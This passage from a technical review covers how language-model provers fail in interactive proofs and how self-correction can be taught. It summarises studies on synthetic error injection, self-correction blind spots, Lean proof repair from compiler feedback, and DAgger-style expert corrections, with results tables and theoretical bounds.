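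To find out why runs failed, Shu and colleagues examined one evaluation of Sol, with 24 passes, and one of Terra, with nine.

| | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 24 | 9 |
| Failed without an adequate method | 8 | 24 |
| Failed despite a broadly right method | 8 | 7 |
| Runs with an error of protocol or tool use | 7 (17.5%) | 18 (45.0%) |

The last row overlaps with the two above it because all the errors it counts occurred in failed runs. These errors include malformed messages, losing track of the state of the exchange and exceeding a resource limit. Terra often lacked a workable method. General hints about how to approach each type of problem reduced the cases it failed without an adequate method from 24 to 18, but it still passed only nine because it now failed 13 despite having a broadly right method.

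The pass rates depend on how Shu and colleagues chose the cases. They kept a case only if Sol could complete it within ten minutes when given the reference solution and an explanation of the hidden structure behind it, and if at least one weaker model failed without that help. Because this excludes problems that were too easy or too hard, the scores don't measure how often models fail at interactive proofs in general. Stronger models have since appeared and would probably score higher.

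MERLIN-BENCH also can't show whether errors compound. A session ends at the first rejection, so nobody sees what the agent would have done next. The agents also rely heavily on writing and running programs. On 18 of the single-certificate cases, Sol's passes fell from 12 to two when its only tool was contact with the verifier. A bug in a program can spoil every message it computes, even if the model isn't influenced by its earlier messages at all. Separating the effect of such a bug from the influence of earlier mistakes would require comparing the messages that follow a correct turn with those that follow an undetected slip such as 6t + 5.

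### From general models to transcript-trained provers

None of these experiments tested a prover that had learned only from accepted transcripts. General language models learn from text in which people make mistakes, repeat them and sometimes correct them, and many then go through reinforcement learning. By contrast, Amit and colleagues trained their greatest-common-divisor model from scratch on correct proofs.

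If self-conditioning comes from text in which one error predicts the next, a prover trained only on correct transcripts may avoid it, because it has had no chance to learn that pattern. But the prover has also never seen anyone withdraw a statement, and Serval's counter suggests that after a mistake it may continue from the false value.

The benefit of thinking may not carry over to sum-check either. Thinking models seem to have resisted self-conditioning partly by ignoring their earlier answers, but a sum-check prover that ignores its own false message almost always loses the exchange. If the prover can withdraw a message, it has to compare that message with a fresh calculation and report the difference.

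Researchers could test this in a small experiment by training a model on accepted transcripts of the counting procedure, under the rule that lets a prover restate a pair of counts before the questioning moves on. They could then replace one of the model's correct splits with a false one that still adds up, and record how often the model withdraws it and how often the verifier accepts in the end. They could plant the error at different levels to see whether recovery gets harder as the exchange goes on, and leave some splits correct to see whether the model also withdraws true statements.

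## Can repair be taught from written examples of mistakes?

If accepted transcripts contain no repairs, a developer can add some. In the counting procedure, a program could take an accepted transcript, change the split of nine from six and three to five and four, and insert a message withdrawing the false counts, followed by the true ones. The model would learn from these transcripts by ordinary next-token prediction, without an expert or any new exchanges. But it would learn from the program's mistakes, and it has to repair its own. Most experiments on this problem use arithmetic, puzzles or mathematics questions with no verifier. The experiments closest to interactive proof use Lean.

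### Pairing wrong answers with right ones

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested two supervised methods as baselines for their own reinforcement-learning method. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer a mathematics problem, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. They gave the same instruction whether the answer was right or wrong.

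In the first method, STaR, the researchers collected many of these two-attempt exchanges, kept those in which a wrong answer became right, and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on them. In the second, Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, as if the second were a revision of the first. They also tried adding exchanges in which both answers were right, so that the model would learn to leave right answers alone. The table gives shares of 500 test problems.

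| Training data | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right exchanges | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right exchanges | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

With Pair-SFT, second attempts were 1.8 points more accurate than first attempts, a net gain of nine problems. The model corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 18 right answers to wrong ones. Before training it had corrected 23, so it hardly got better at repair, and nearly all of its improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. When the training data also contained exchanges in which both attempts were right, no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

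Kumar and colleagues diagnosed two failures. One is that the mistakes in the data differ from those the model makes after training. Gemini had written the wrong answers itself, but it did so before fine-tuning, which changes what a model writes. As training continued, the model corrected more of the stored first attempts and fewer of its current ones. The same pattern appeared in code. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at fixing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but the trained model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs. Without the training, revision raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

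The other failure is that many of the fine-tuned models' second attempts repeated the first with few or no edits. Copying is safe whenever the first answer was right, so a model that can't locate its mistakes loses little by copying. According to Kumar and colleagues, training on the model's current mistakes can fix the mismatch but not this tendency to copy.

### Injecting errors into correct solutions

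A developer who generates the mistakes with a program can control exactly what they look like. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, took this idea from self-driving cars, where engineers shift the camera's position during training and teach the policy to steer back into its lane. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers step by step and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles in which every move fills a cell that has only one possible number.

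To inject an error, their program replaced one correct step with three:

1. A wrong step, such as 9872 + 86380 = 106252, where the true sum is 96252.
2. The words "Ah! I made a mistake".
3. The original correct step.

The training loss covered only the second and third parts. This technique, called loss masking, kept the wrong step in the context without training the model to write it. In the training data, 80% of solutions were entirely correct and 20% had one to four errors injected at random positions.

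The researchers tried to make the injected errors realistic. They first trained models on correct solutions only, studied the mistakes these models made, and wrote a program to imitate them, for instance by adding a carry where none belongs. To test the program on multiplication, they collected 100 real mistakes from each model and generated 10,000 wrong versions of each step where a mistake occurred. The program reproduced the exact mistake at least once for 95.3% of Qwen's mistakes, 96.0% of Llama's and 99.0% of Gemma's. One match in 10,000 is weak evidence that the imitation is realistic, but for 70% of Qwen's mistakes, the program produced the exact mistake more than 15% of the time.

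They then gave each error-trained model a partial solution that ended in a mistake. They counted the mistake as recognised if the model wrote the admission next, and as corrected if the right step followed. The real mistakes came from a version of each model trained only on correct solutions, so they were probably similar to the tested model's own mistakes but not identical.

| Model and task | Measure | Injected errors | Real errors |
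|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

Final accuracy in multiplication rose by less than 5% for every model. In Sudoku it rose by roughly 10% for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma. Giving the admission and the correction more weight in training made little difference.

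A model can fail to recognise a mistake even when it has trained on that same mistake, possibly because the injected errors had the right content but were in the wrong places. Suppose a model checks a step by recalculating it. The program injects errors at random steps, most of which the model can calculate correctly, so its new result differs from the wrong one and reveals the error. A real mistake occurs at a step the model gets wrong, so if it recalculates, it may well get the same wrong number and find nothing to correct. This explanation fits Qwen's behaviour in multiplication, where it wrote the same wrong step again in a quarter of the cases in which it failed to correct a real error.

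The explanation fits Sudoku less well, because a player can check a move against its row, column and block without solving the puzzle. Wu and colleagues added Sudoku to their study for this reason, but they measured how well the injected errors covered the real ones for multiplication and not for Sudoku. Half of the injected Sudoku errors were invalid moves, and half filled a cell that still had several candidates. If Qwen's real mistakes followed a different pattern, some of the fall from 94% to 8% could come from poor coverage.

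### A blind spot for errors in the model's own reply

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, reports a much more encouraging result. He placed the same wrong solution either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot compares the two:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message).

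For example, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of errors in grade-school problems when the errors came from the user, but from only 1.9% when they were in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors, since they corrected the same errors when they appeared in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to fine-tuning data. In several widely used datasets, more than half the examples contain no words that typically introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

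He then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such reasoning traces with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

| Test | User's error, before and after | Error in own reply, before and after | Blind spot, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7%, 67.8% | 13.6%, 61.9% | 82.9%, 8.8% |
| Grade-school problems | 65.2%, 55.6% | 1.9%, 36.3% | 97.1%, 34.7% |
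| Harder mathematics | 18.1%, 29.5% | 2.0%, 23.2% | 88.9%, 21.2% |

Because the blind spot is a ratio, it also shrinks when a model gets worse at correcting users, which happened in two of the three tests. If accuracy on users' errors in grade-school problems had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have fallen to 44% instead of 35%. But most of the improvement is real, since the model went from almost never recovering from an error in its own reply to doing so in over a third of these problems. Over 98% of the traces weren't about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of reconsidering what it has written.

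### How far do the two studies disagree?

Wu and colleagues' models also recognised most of the errors that a program had inserted. The disappointing results came from real errors, whereas Tsui measured the 76.0% reduction on errors he had placed in the model's reply. His dataset of harder mathematics contains real mistakes by language models, but none made by Llama-3.1-8B.

Tsui also examined mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these as the user's work, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. A habit of reconsidering can help with those few, but it might not be enough for the rest, because there is no evidence that the models could produce the right answers.

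The studies also defined success differently. Tsui counted a right final answer up to 1,024 tokens after the error, while Wu and colleagues looked only at the next two steps, so they missed any later correction. That can't explain the whole gap, because final accuracy in Wu and colleagues' experiment barely rose in most cases. The training data may also matter, because reasoning traces contain many kinds of second thoughts in a model's own words, while Wu and colleagues used one fixed phrase.

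Model size is another difference, since Llama-3.1-8B is at least five times as large as their models. But McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, fine-tuned the same Llama model, also with LoRA, and got a result closer to Wu and colleagues'. Their training examples started off topic, admitted the mistake and then answered the question. As in the arithmetic study, the loss left out the mistaken part. They tested the model by adding a fixed signal to its activations that pushed it towards an unrelated subject. Training on more correction examples made the model stop and start again more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

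The signal that caused the mistake stayed on while the model tried to correct itself. In a separate test on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues gave the model its own off-topic openings with the signal turned off. About 95% of its restarts then improved the answer, compared with about 50% when the signal was on. A model's own arithmetic slip is more like the case with the signal on, because whatever made it miscalculate is still present when it checks. Planted errors are more like the case with the signal off, which may be the main reason training on them looks better when researchers also test on them.

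What the model learned before fine-tuning also matters. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on artificial grade-school problems, where a program can insert mistakes and correct them without error. Models whose original training included mistakes followed by corrections solved more problems than models trained on the same number of tokens of error-free solutions. This held even when about half the steps had an inserted mistake. Masking the mistakes was unnecessary because the models still rarely wrote wrong steps themselves. Fine-tuning on corrections with LoRA did not significantly improve models first trained only on correct solutions, but retraining all their weights on a large number of corrections did.

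Together with Tsui's result, this suggests that light fine-tuning can bring out an existing ability to correct mistakes but can't create one. Llama-3.1-8B had probably seen many corrections in ordinary text, and the word "Wait" was enough to prompt it to correct itself. A prover trained from scratch on accepted transcripts, like the greatest-common-divisor model, would have no such ability, so its developer should mix repairs into the transcripts from the beginning.

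### Collecting the model's own failures

A developer can use the model's own failures instead of invented mistakes. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems eight times each. They cut each failed solution off halfway, had the model continue it five times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. They computed the training loss only on the continuations.

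Training on 6,000 of these recoveries raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition from 30.0% to 37.5%. Training on the same number of fully correct solutions raised it to 34.7%, which is 2.8 points lower. Across seven benchmarks and two model sizes, the advantage of recoveries ranged from 0.3 to 3.3 points. That is consistent but small, and some of it may not come from learning repair. The first half of a failed solution may not contain the mistake, and when it doesn't, the model only learns to finish a hard problem that it had started well.

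The method also keeps only failures from which the model can already recover. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, addresses this with hints. The model gets up to eight attempts with a hint that identifies the wrong step, then eight more at each of two levels of greater detail. If all of these fail, a stronger model gets one attempt. Training uses the first continuation that a fixed verifier accepts, after a check for anything that came from the hints. For *ReTerm* (2026), by contrast, a stronger model wrote all of the roughly 10,000 continuations, starting from another model's failed sessions at a computer terminal.

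All these datasets record how the model failed before training. As Pair-SFT showed, a model can get better at correcting its old mistakes but worse at correcting its new ones, so a developer may need to collect failures again as the model changes. *RIPPLE* (2026), a method for coding agents, uses written recoveries only to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

### Lean proofs with feedback from the checker

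When a proof fails in Lean, the checker reports where and why, so a prover doesn't have to find the mistake unaided. Gupta, Limperg and Ghai (2025), in *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, used this feedback to turn finished proofs into multi-turn exchanges. They started with about 120,000 correct proofs by an existing prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, and split the roughly 75,000 that contained several intermediate claims into steps. The first turn states the proof's main claims, with a placeholder where the proof of each should go. Later turns fill in a few of these proofs at a time, and Lean checks every version.

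They then added about 27,000 examples of fixing errors. In roughly 15,000, a failed proof or outline by Goedel-Prover came before a correct one. For the other 12,000, a large general model corrupted a step in a correct proof, and Lean supplied the error message. Error-fixing examples made up 18% of the final training mix.

In one exchange, the trained model was asked to prove that y = 10 if √(19 + 3y) = 7. In its first turn, it wrote the steps 19 + 3y = 49, 3y = 30 and y = 10, but left all three proofs blank. Lean confirmed that the outline was valid but incomplete. The model then filled the gaps, but used a theorem about square roots that doesn't exist. Lean reported the unknown name and its position, and in the third turn the model replaced it with the right theorem.

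Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in stages and gave it up to eight turns on each problem in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics in Lean.

| Model and setting | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6% |
| Trained on whole proofs | 38.9% |
| Also trained on multi-turn proofs and error fixing | 50.4% |
| Same model, shown only its latest attempt and Lean's response | 58.6% |
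| Same, with four separate eight-turn runs | 68.9% |

The model trained on whole proofs did better with eight independent attempts than with eight turns, so it made little use of Lean's feedback. After training on error fixing, a model with eight turns and a short context proved more than the other versions did with 32 independent attempts. It also solved many more problems by fixing a genuine error, as opposed to filling a gap in a valid outline. An intermediate version, trained on multi-turn proofs without the error examples, proved fewer problems than the whole-proof model in the first turn but more in later turns. The researchers credit the error-fixing stage with the key improvement from the third turn onward. That stage also repeated the multi-turn proofs, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. They leave the best proportion and types of error examples to future work.

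Showing the model only its latest attempt added another 8.2 points without further training. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the shorter context, though it could also help that the model no longer conditions on its earlier failures. Dropping old attempts is harmless here because Lean checks only the current proof.

None of the error examples came from Qwen3-8B, yet they helped it repair its own proofs. Lean's feedback probably explains much of the contrast with the arithmetic study, where Wu and colleagues' models often failed to recognise a real error. Lean reports that there is an error and roughly where it is, though the model still has to find a correction.

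Results from a larger dataset suggest that the kind of mistake matters even with this help. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made 260,000 faulty proofs from about 39,500 correct ones and paired each with Lean's error message. After training on them, a model with 4 billion parameters repaired 27.4% of faulty proofs in one attempt, up from 1.1%. The test proofs were new, but their errors were introduced in the same ways as those in training. For Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which was already proficient in Lean, the gain depended heavily on how the errors were introduced.

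| Source of the error | Repaired before training | Repaired after training |
|---|---|---|
| A program swapped one or more tactics (commands that carry out proof steps) | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| A program swapped a theorem for a related one | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| A language model rewrote one line | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| A language model rewrote the rest of the proof | 19.4% | 20.8% |

The training more than doubled the success rate on mechanical swaps but barely changed it on faulty lines written by a language model, which are probably closer to a prover's real mistakes. These lines made up only about a sixth of the training data, and the test included just 344 of them, so more examples might help, but they are hard to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model to introduce an interesting error, it kept making the same few superficial changes.

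### Errors that the verifier doesn't report

Lean's feedback is unusually helpful to the prover. In the counting procedure, the verifier's queries don't reveal mistakes, so transcripts with injected withdrawals would resemble Wu and colleagues' data more than Gupta and colleagues'. The model might learn to withdraw false splits that a program planted but miss its own.

A developer could make the task more like Lean by giving the prover a program that checks its messages before it sends them. In sum-check, for example, the program could test each polynomial at a third point and report any mismatch. The model would then only need to learn how to respond to the report, and written examples of mistakes seem much better at teaching that than at teaching a model to find its own errors. This works only where direct calculation is feasible, and the early rounds of a large sum-check may require too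 much computation.

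## Does it help when an expert corrects the model's own turns?

An expert who responds to the model's current exchanges can correct the mistakes it makes now, whereas written examples of mistakes come from a program, another model or an earlier version of the model in training. The expert could be an honest prover, a person or a stronger model. Researchers have tested this mainly in games and on software repair, so most of what it implies for interactive proof is inferred from tasks without a formal verifier.

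### Labelling the contexts the model reaches

Most methods of this kind build on DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011:

1. Train a first model on the expert's own exchanges.
2. Let the current model carry out new exchanges.
3. In every context the model reached, record what the expert would have done there.
4. Add these labelled contexts to all the earlier data, and retrain the model on everything.
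5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the model that does best in validation.

The expert labels each turn, but the dialogue continues from the model's own action. In the counting procedure, a model might split nine into five and four. The expert would label that turn with six and three, but the verifier would continue from five and four. If the rules allow a withdrawal, the expert could then label the next turn with one, giving the model an example that accepted transcripts lack.

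In Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues' expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of each move. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck. A cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, and more demonstrations didn't help. With DAgger, the early players got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those moments and later players learned to escape. In a kart-racing game, a cloned driver kept falling off the track however many laps it trained on. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off.

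The gain was smaller in a task that resembles text generation. The learner read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess to help identify the next letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. Only a small part of the learner's input depended on its own guesses, whereas a prover continues from everything it has written.

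### When the bound improves on cloning

DAgger's guarantee depends on e′, the average rate at which the model disagrees with the expert in contexts from the model's own exchanges, and u, the largest increase in total loss that one wrong turn can cause if the expert plays every turn after it.

Suppose the expert plays all H turns of an exchange, and the model then takes over one turn at a time, starting with the first. At each handover, the expert still plays all later turns, so the change adds no loss if the two agree at that turn and at most u if they disagree. After H handovers the model plays the whole exchange, so its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at most u·H·e′.

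With a penalty on every turn, the bound for cloning was H²e, where e is the error rate in the demonstrator's contexts. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few turns, u is a small constant and DAgger's bound grows only linearly with H. If one mistake ruins every later turn, u can be as large as H, and the bound grows quadratically again.

When the whole exchange gets a single verdict, u is the most that one wrong turn can lower the chance of acceptance if the expert finishes the exchange. For 20 turns and a 1% disagreement rate, the bound is 20% if u is 1, which is no better than cloning's bound at the same error rate. If u is 0.1, the bound is 2%.

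The model also needs a low e′, which can be harder to achieve than a low e because e′ covers the unusual contexts that the model creates. Ross and colleagues guarantee a low e′ for at least one of the successive models if some model in the class can imitate the expert on all the collected contexts and the retraining has no regret. No regret means that the average loss of the successive models, each measured on its own contexts, approaches the loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data has this property when the loss is strongly convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, but the loss for neural networks isn't. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to u·H.

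DAgger may not beat cloning with the log loss even when u is small. For a deterministic, realizable expert and a single verdict, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* bounds cloning's loss after n exchanges by a constant times log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of models in the class. DAgger's corresponding bound is u·H·log|Π|/n. If the model uses the same parameters at every turn, DAgger has the better guarantee only when u is below 1/H. With 20 turns, that requires an expert who never fails on its own exchanges to win at least 95% of the time after any single mistake. If the model has to learn a separate rule for each turn, the extra factor H disappears, and DAgger has the better bound whenever u is well below 1.

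These are upper bounds, so DAgger may do much better than its bound. But the same paper proves that no interactive method can improve on cloning's guarantee for every model class, so any advantage must depend on the particular task, expert or model.

### Letting an expert finish the task

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a student model starts repairing software, and a stronger model, the expert, takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert receives no indication that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one run, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns without finding it, and the expert then found and fixed it.

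The researchers kept a run only if the repaired program passed its unit tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. DAgger's labels can't be filtered this way, because each label covers only one turn and doesn't lead to a final program that can be tested. But DAgger's theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to takeovers, because the contexts after the switch come partly from the expert.

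The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 31.2% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Further cloning on 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%, while training on a mixture of 961 takeovers and 2,000 complete expert runs raised it to 40.0%. The mixture therefore solved 20 more issues than cloning with about the same amount of data, which is a useful gain, though some of it could be luck.

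The gain depended heavily on which turns and runs the researchers left out. The next table shows the share of issues solved. The results for the smaller student, which has 7 billion parameters, come from a different test, SWE-bench Lite.

| Training | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before takeover training | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Takeover training | 17% | 40% |
| Without the repetition filter | 11% | 36.4% |
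| Also training on the student's turns | 17% | 31.8% |

The repetition filter removed runs in which a model took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. It removed 8.5% of the smaller student's runs and 3.6% of the larger student's. All the removed runs had passed the unit tests, yet keeping them in the training data left the smaller student worse than before training. A prover's developer might face the same problem, since an exchange that the verifier accepts can still contain behavior that the model shouldn't copy.

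Lauffer and colleagues also compared early and late takeovers. Takeovers in turns 0–6 led to a score of 31%, those in turns 7–15 to 32.4%, and those in turns 16–30 to 32.6%. Later takeovers expose the expert to more of the student's behaviour, which may be why they helped more, but the scores differ by only eight issues at most.

### A teacher's label for every turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies DAgger itself to LLM agents working on software tasks. At each turn, the teacher acts with probability β and the student acts otherwise, but the training label is always the teacher's choice. β starts high so that the teacher keeps early runs from failing, then falls towards zero as the student improves.

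The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. The researchers also tried a version in which the teacher took over once and finished the run. They tested every model on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified issues.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
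| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Teacher takes over once | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher and student mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token the student writes. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, trained on only 293 tasks here, while the other methods had 2,338. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

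The smaller student solved about 20 more issues with mixed turns than with cloning, and the larger student solved about 30 more. Much of the gain from cloning probably came from learning to submit a solution at all. The smaller student submitted one for 52.1% of issues before training and 97.6% after cloning. Mixing turns barely changed this rate (97.9%), so its further gain came from better solutions.

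### How far do cloned agents drift?

Both studies also measured how a cloned student departs from its expert. Lauffer and colleagues ran each model 50 times on each of ten tasks and converted the history at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers representing its content. They then compared the student's histories with the expert's using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets of points differ in position and spread. The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. The distance between different samples of the expert's own runs stayed small throughout.

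This confirms that cloned agents reach contexts the expert rarely sees, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they make there. A history can differ from the expert's without being worse, and an early difference stays in every later history.

Li and colleagues measured disagreement more directly. They had the smaller student carry out 100 tasks and, in the contexts it reached, compared the probabilities that the student and the teacher gave to each token the student produced. The average logarithm of the ratio of student to teacher probability, called the reverse KL divergence, is zero when the two models predict identically. During cloning it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. With mixed turns it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Past a certain point, more training on the teacher's runs made the student agree less with the teacher in the contexts the student itself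 created.

### An advantage that needs only one turn

Expert corrections may produce these gains by stopping errors from compounding over many turns. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that non-realizability is a separate cause, which can matter even in a single turn.

To test this, they improved a base model with reinforcement learning, then trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate the improved one. This guaranteed that the students could represent the expert. On number puzzles and mathematics problems, cloning matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. But when the demonstrations for grade-school problems came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much stronger model, cloning fell well short of the expert. In both software studies the expert was a different and usually much larger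 model, so non-realizability could explain part of their gains. Those tasks also had many turns, and neither study separated the effect of non-realizability from that of the number of turns.

Non-realizability can hurt cloning in one turn, as a variant of an earlier example shows. Suppose a demonstrator proves 99% of claims by contradiction and 1% by direct calculation, and the model can only carry out calculations. Its best policy is to calculate every time, but only about ten transcripts in 1,000 show how. Zhang and colleagues measure this mismatch by C, the largest ratio of the probability that the best available student policy gives a response to the probability that the expert gives it. Here C is 1/0.01, or 100. They prove that in the worst case, any method that learns only from N demonstrations has a loss on the order of C·log|Π|/N, up to a maximum of about 1.

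Interaction helps because the model writes calculations itself, and the expert can respond to each one. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the expert reports how likely they would be to write the model's response themselves. This works only if, among the responses the model can produce, the ones the expert prefers tend to be correct. An expert who finds calculations inelegant might rate a correct one as less likely than a fluent but wrong argument.

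The expert can also help when the demonstrator's opening is hard for a model to copy but the model can recover from its own. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives a two-turn example in which the expert chooses its first move by a complicated random rule, but a simple second move can make up for any first move. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can learn just the second move. For a prover, this would help only if the rules leave a good reply to every opening.

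Zhang and colleagues' results also give reason for caution about measured drift. DeepSeek-R1 and a much smaller model trained on its outputs differed by only 5.5 percentage points in accuracy on competition mathematics. But their answer lengths alone showed that their response distributions differed by at least 30 percentage points in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of responses.

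### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

A recent theoretical result gives interaction a much larger advantage, which can grow exponentially with the horizon. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, cite it as one of the known cases in which on-policy learning beats cloning. It comes from Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, and its main version rests on these assumptions:

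- At each step, the demonstrator follows a perfect policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes a random wrong turn, or noise.
- The learner knows η and the distribution of the noise.
- The learner's class contains the perfect policy, which is the one it has to match.
- The learner never sees a reward or verdict.

A simple case shows why this is so hard for cloning. Suppose two candidate policies differ only at the last turn and behave alike after any noise. A transcript can distinguish them only if its first H − 1 turns contain no noise. With η = 5%, about one transcript in 160 meets this condition when H is 100, and about one in 27,000 when H is 200. An interactive learner can play the early turns without noise and ask the demonstrator only about the last one. The answer there is reliable at least 95% of the time.

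The number of transcripts cloning needs in the worst case grows in proportion to (1 − η)<sup>−H</sup>, while Sriraman and colleagues give an interactive method for which the number of rounds grows no faster than H². They also cover noise the learner doesn't know in advance, if the perfect policy is deterministic and the noise is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on a few actions.

They tested the theory on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with the intermediate steps written out. The noisy expert corrupted 20% of tokens until the first error, then every token after it. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert, while their method reached perfect accuracy. In that method, the student always writes its most likely token when it generates an exchange, so it doesn't reproduce the expert's noise. With a clean expert,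 cloning learned fastest. The expert's replies were useless after an error, so the student must have succeeded by getting further before making a mistake, rather than by learning to repair one.

A prover's developer is often better off than this learner because the verifier accepts or rejects each transcript. Under a strict verifier, discarding rejected transcripts removes almost all the noise, but most transcripts may be rejected. A demonstrator that gets 99% of its messages right completes a 400-round sum-check only 1.8% of the time, so each accepted transcript takes about 56 attempts. If the honest prover is an exact program, there is no noise and the exponential gap doesn't arise.

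The closest theory to proof exchanges concerns the verifier rather than the prover. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies a model that learns to verify reasoning by imitating an expert verifier. In the worst case, after m transcripts, a cloned verifier must either reject a constant share of correct reasoning or have a soundness error on the order of d/m, where d measures the complexity of the verifier class. Interactive training reduces the soundness error to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. If d is 100 and m is 10,000, the error falls from roughly 1% to 0.01%. The expert's transcripts don't include what follows mistakes the expert doesn't make, and a cloned prover's training data has the same gap.

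### What could an expert prover write after a false claim?

In software, an expert who takes over can usually undo a bad edit, so one mistake does little lasting harm. The gains seen in software should therefore transfer best to exchanges that also allow repair, such as Lean with retries or the counting procedure with withdrawals. Nobody has measured this for a prover trained on accepted transcripts.

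In a strict protocol, however, an expert who takes over after a false claim will almost certainly still lose, because soundness holds against every prover. After the slip to 6t + 5 in the sum-check example, the expert could label the next turn with the honest reply, which loses at once, or with a reply that fits the false claim, which almost certainly loses later.

So u is close to 1, and labels after the slip can't raise verifiability. A label that fits the false claim might even do harm by teaching the model to defend false statements, which a judge might accept. It would be better to stop labelling at the first false message and use the expert's reply to the context just before that message.

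If the honest prover is deterministic, the demonstrator could also have reached that earlier context, because the model had made no mistakes yet. DAgger then adds no new kind of context worth learning from. The developer can still use it to find which true claims the model handles badly and collect more examples of those.

Takeovers would add even less if the developer kept only accepted exchanges. The verifier would reject nearly every exchange where the student had made a mistake, and the rest would start with correct student messages and end with ordinary expert ones. This filter worked for software, but here it would remove the mistakes the expert was supposed to correct.

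If the rules allow withdrawals, the filter would keep successful repairs, but the expert must take over in time to make them. Suppose an exchange has ten splits and the prover can restate a pair of counts only before the next question. If the expert takes over once, at a random turn, the chance that this comes right after a given slip is about one in ten. In DAgger the expert labels every turn, so the labels would always include the turn when a withdrawal is still possible.

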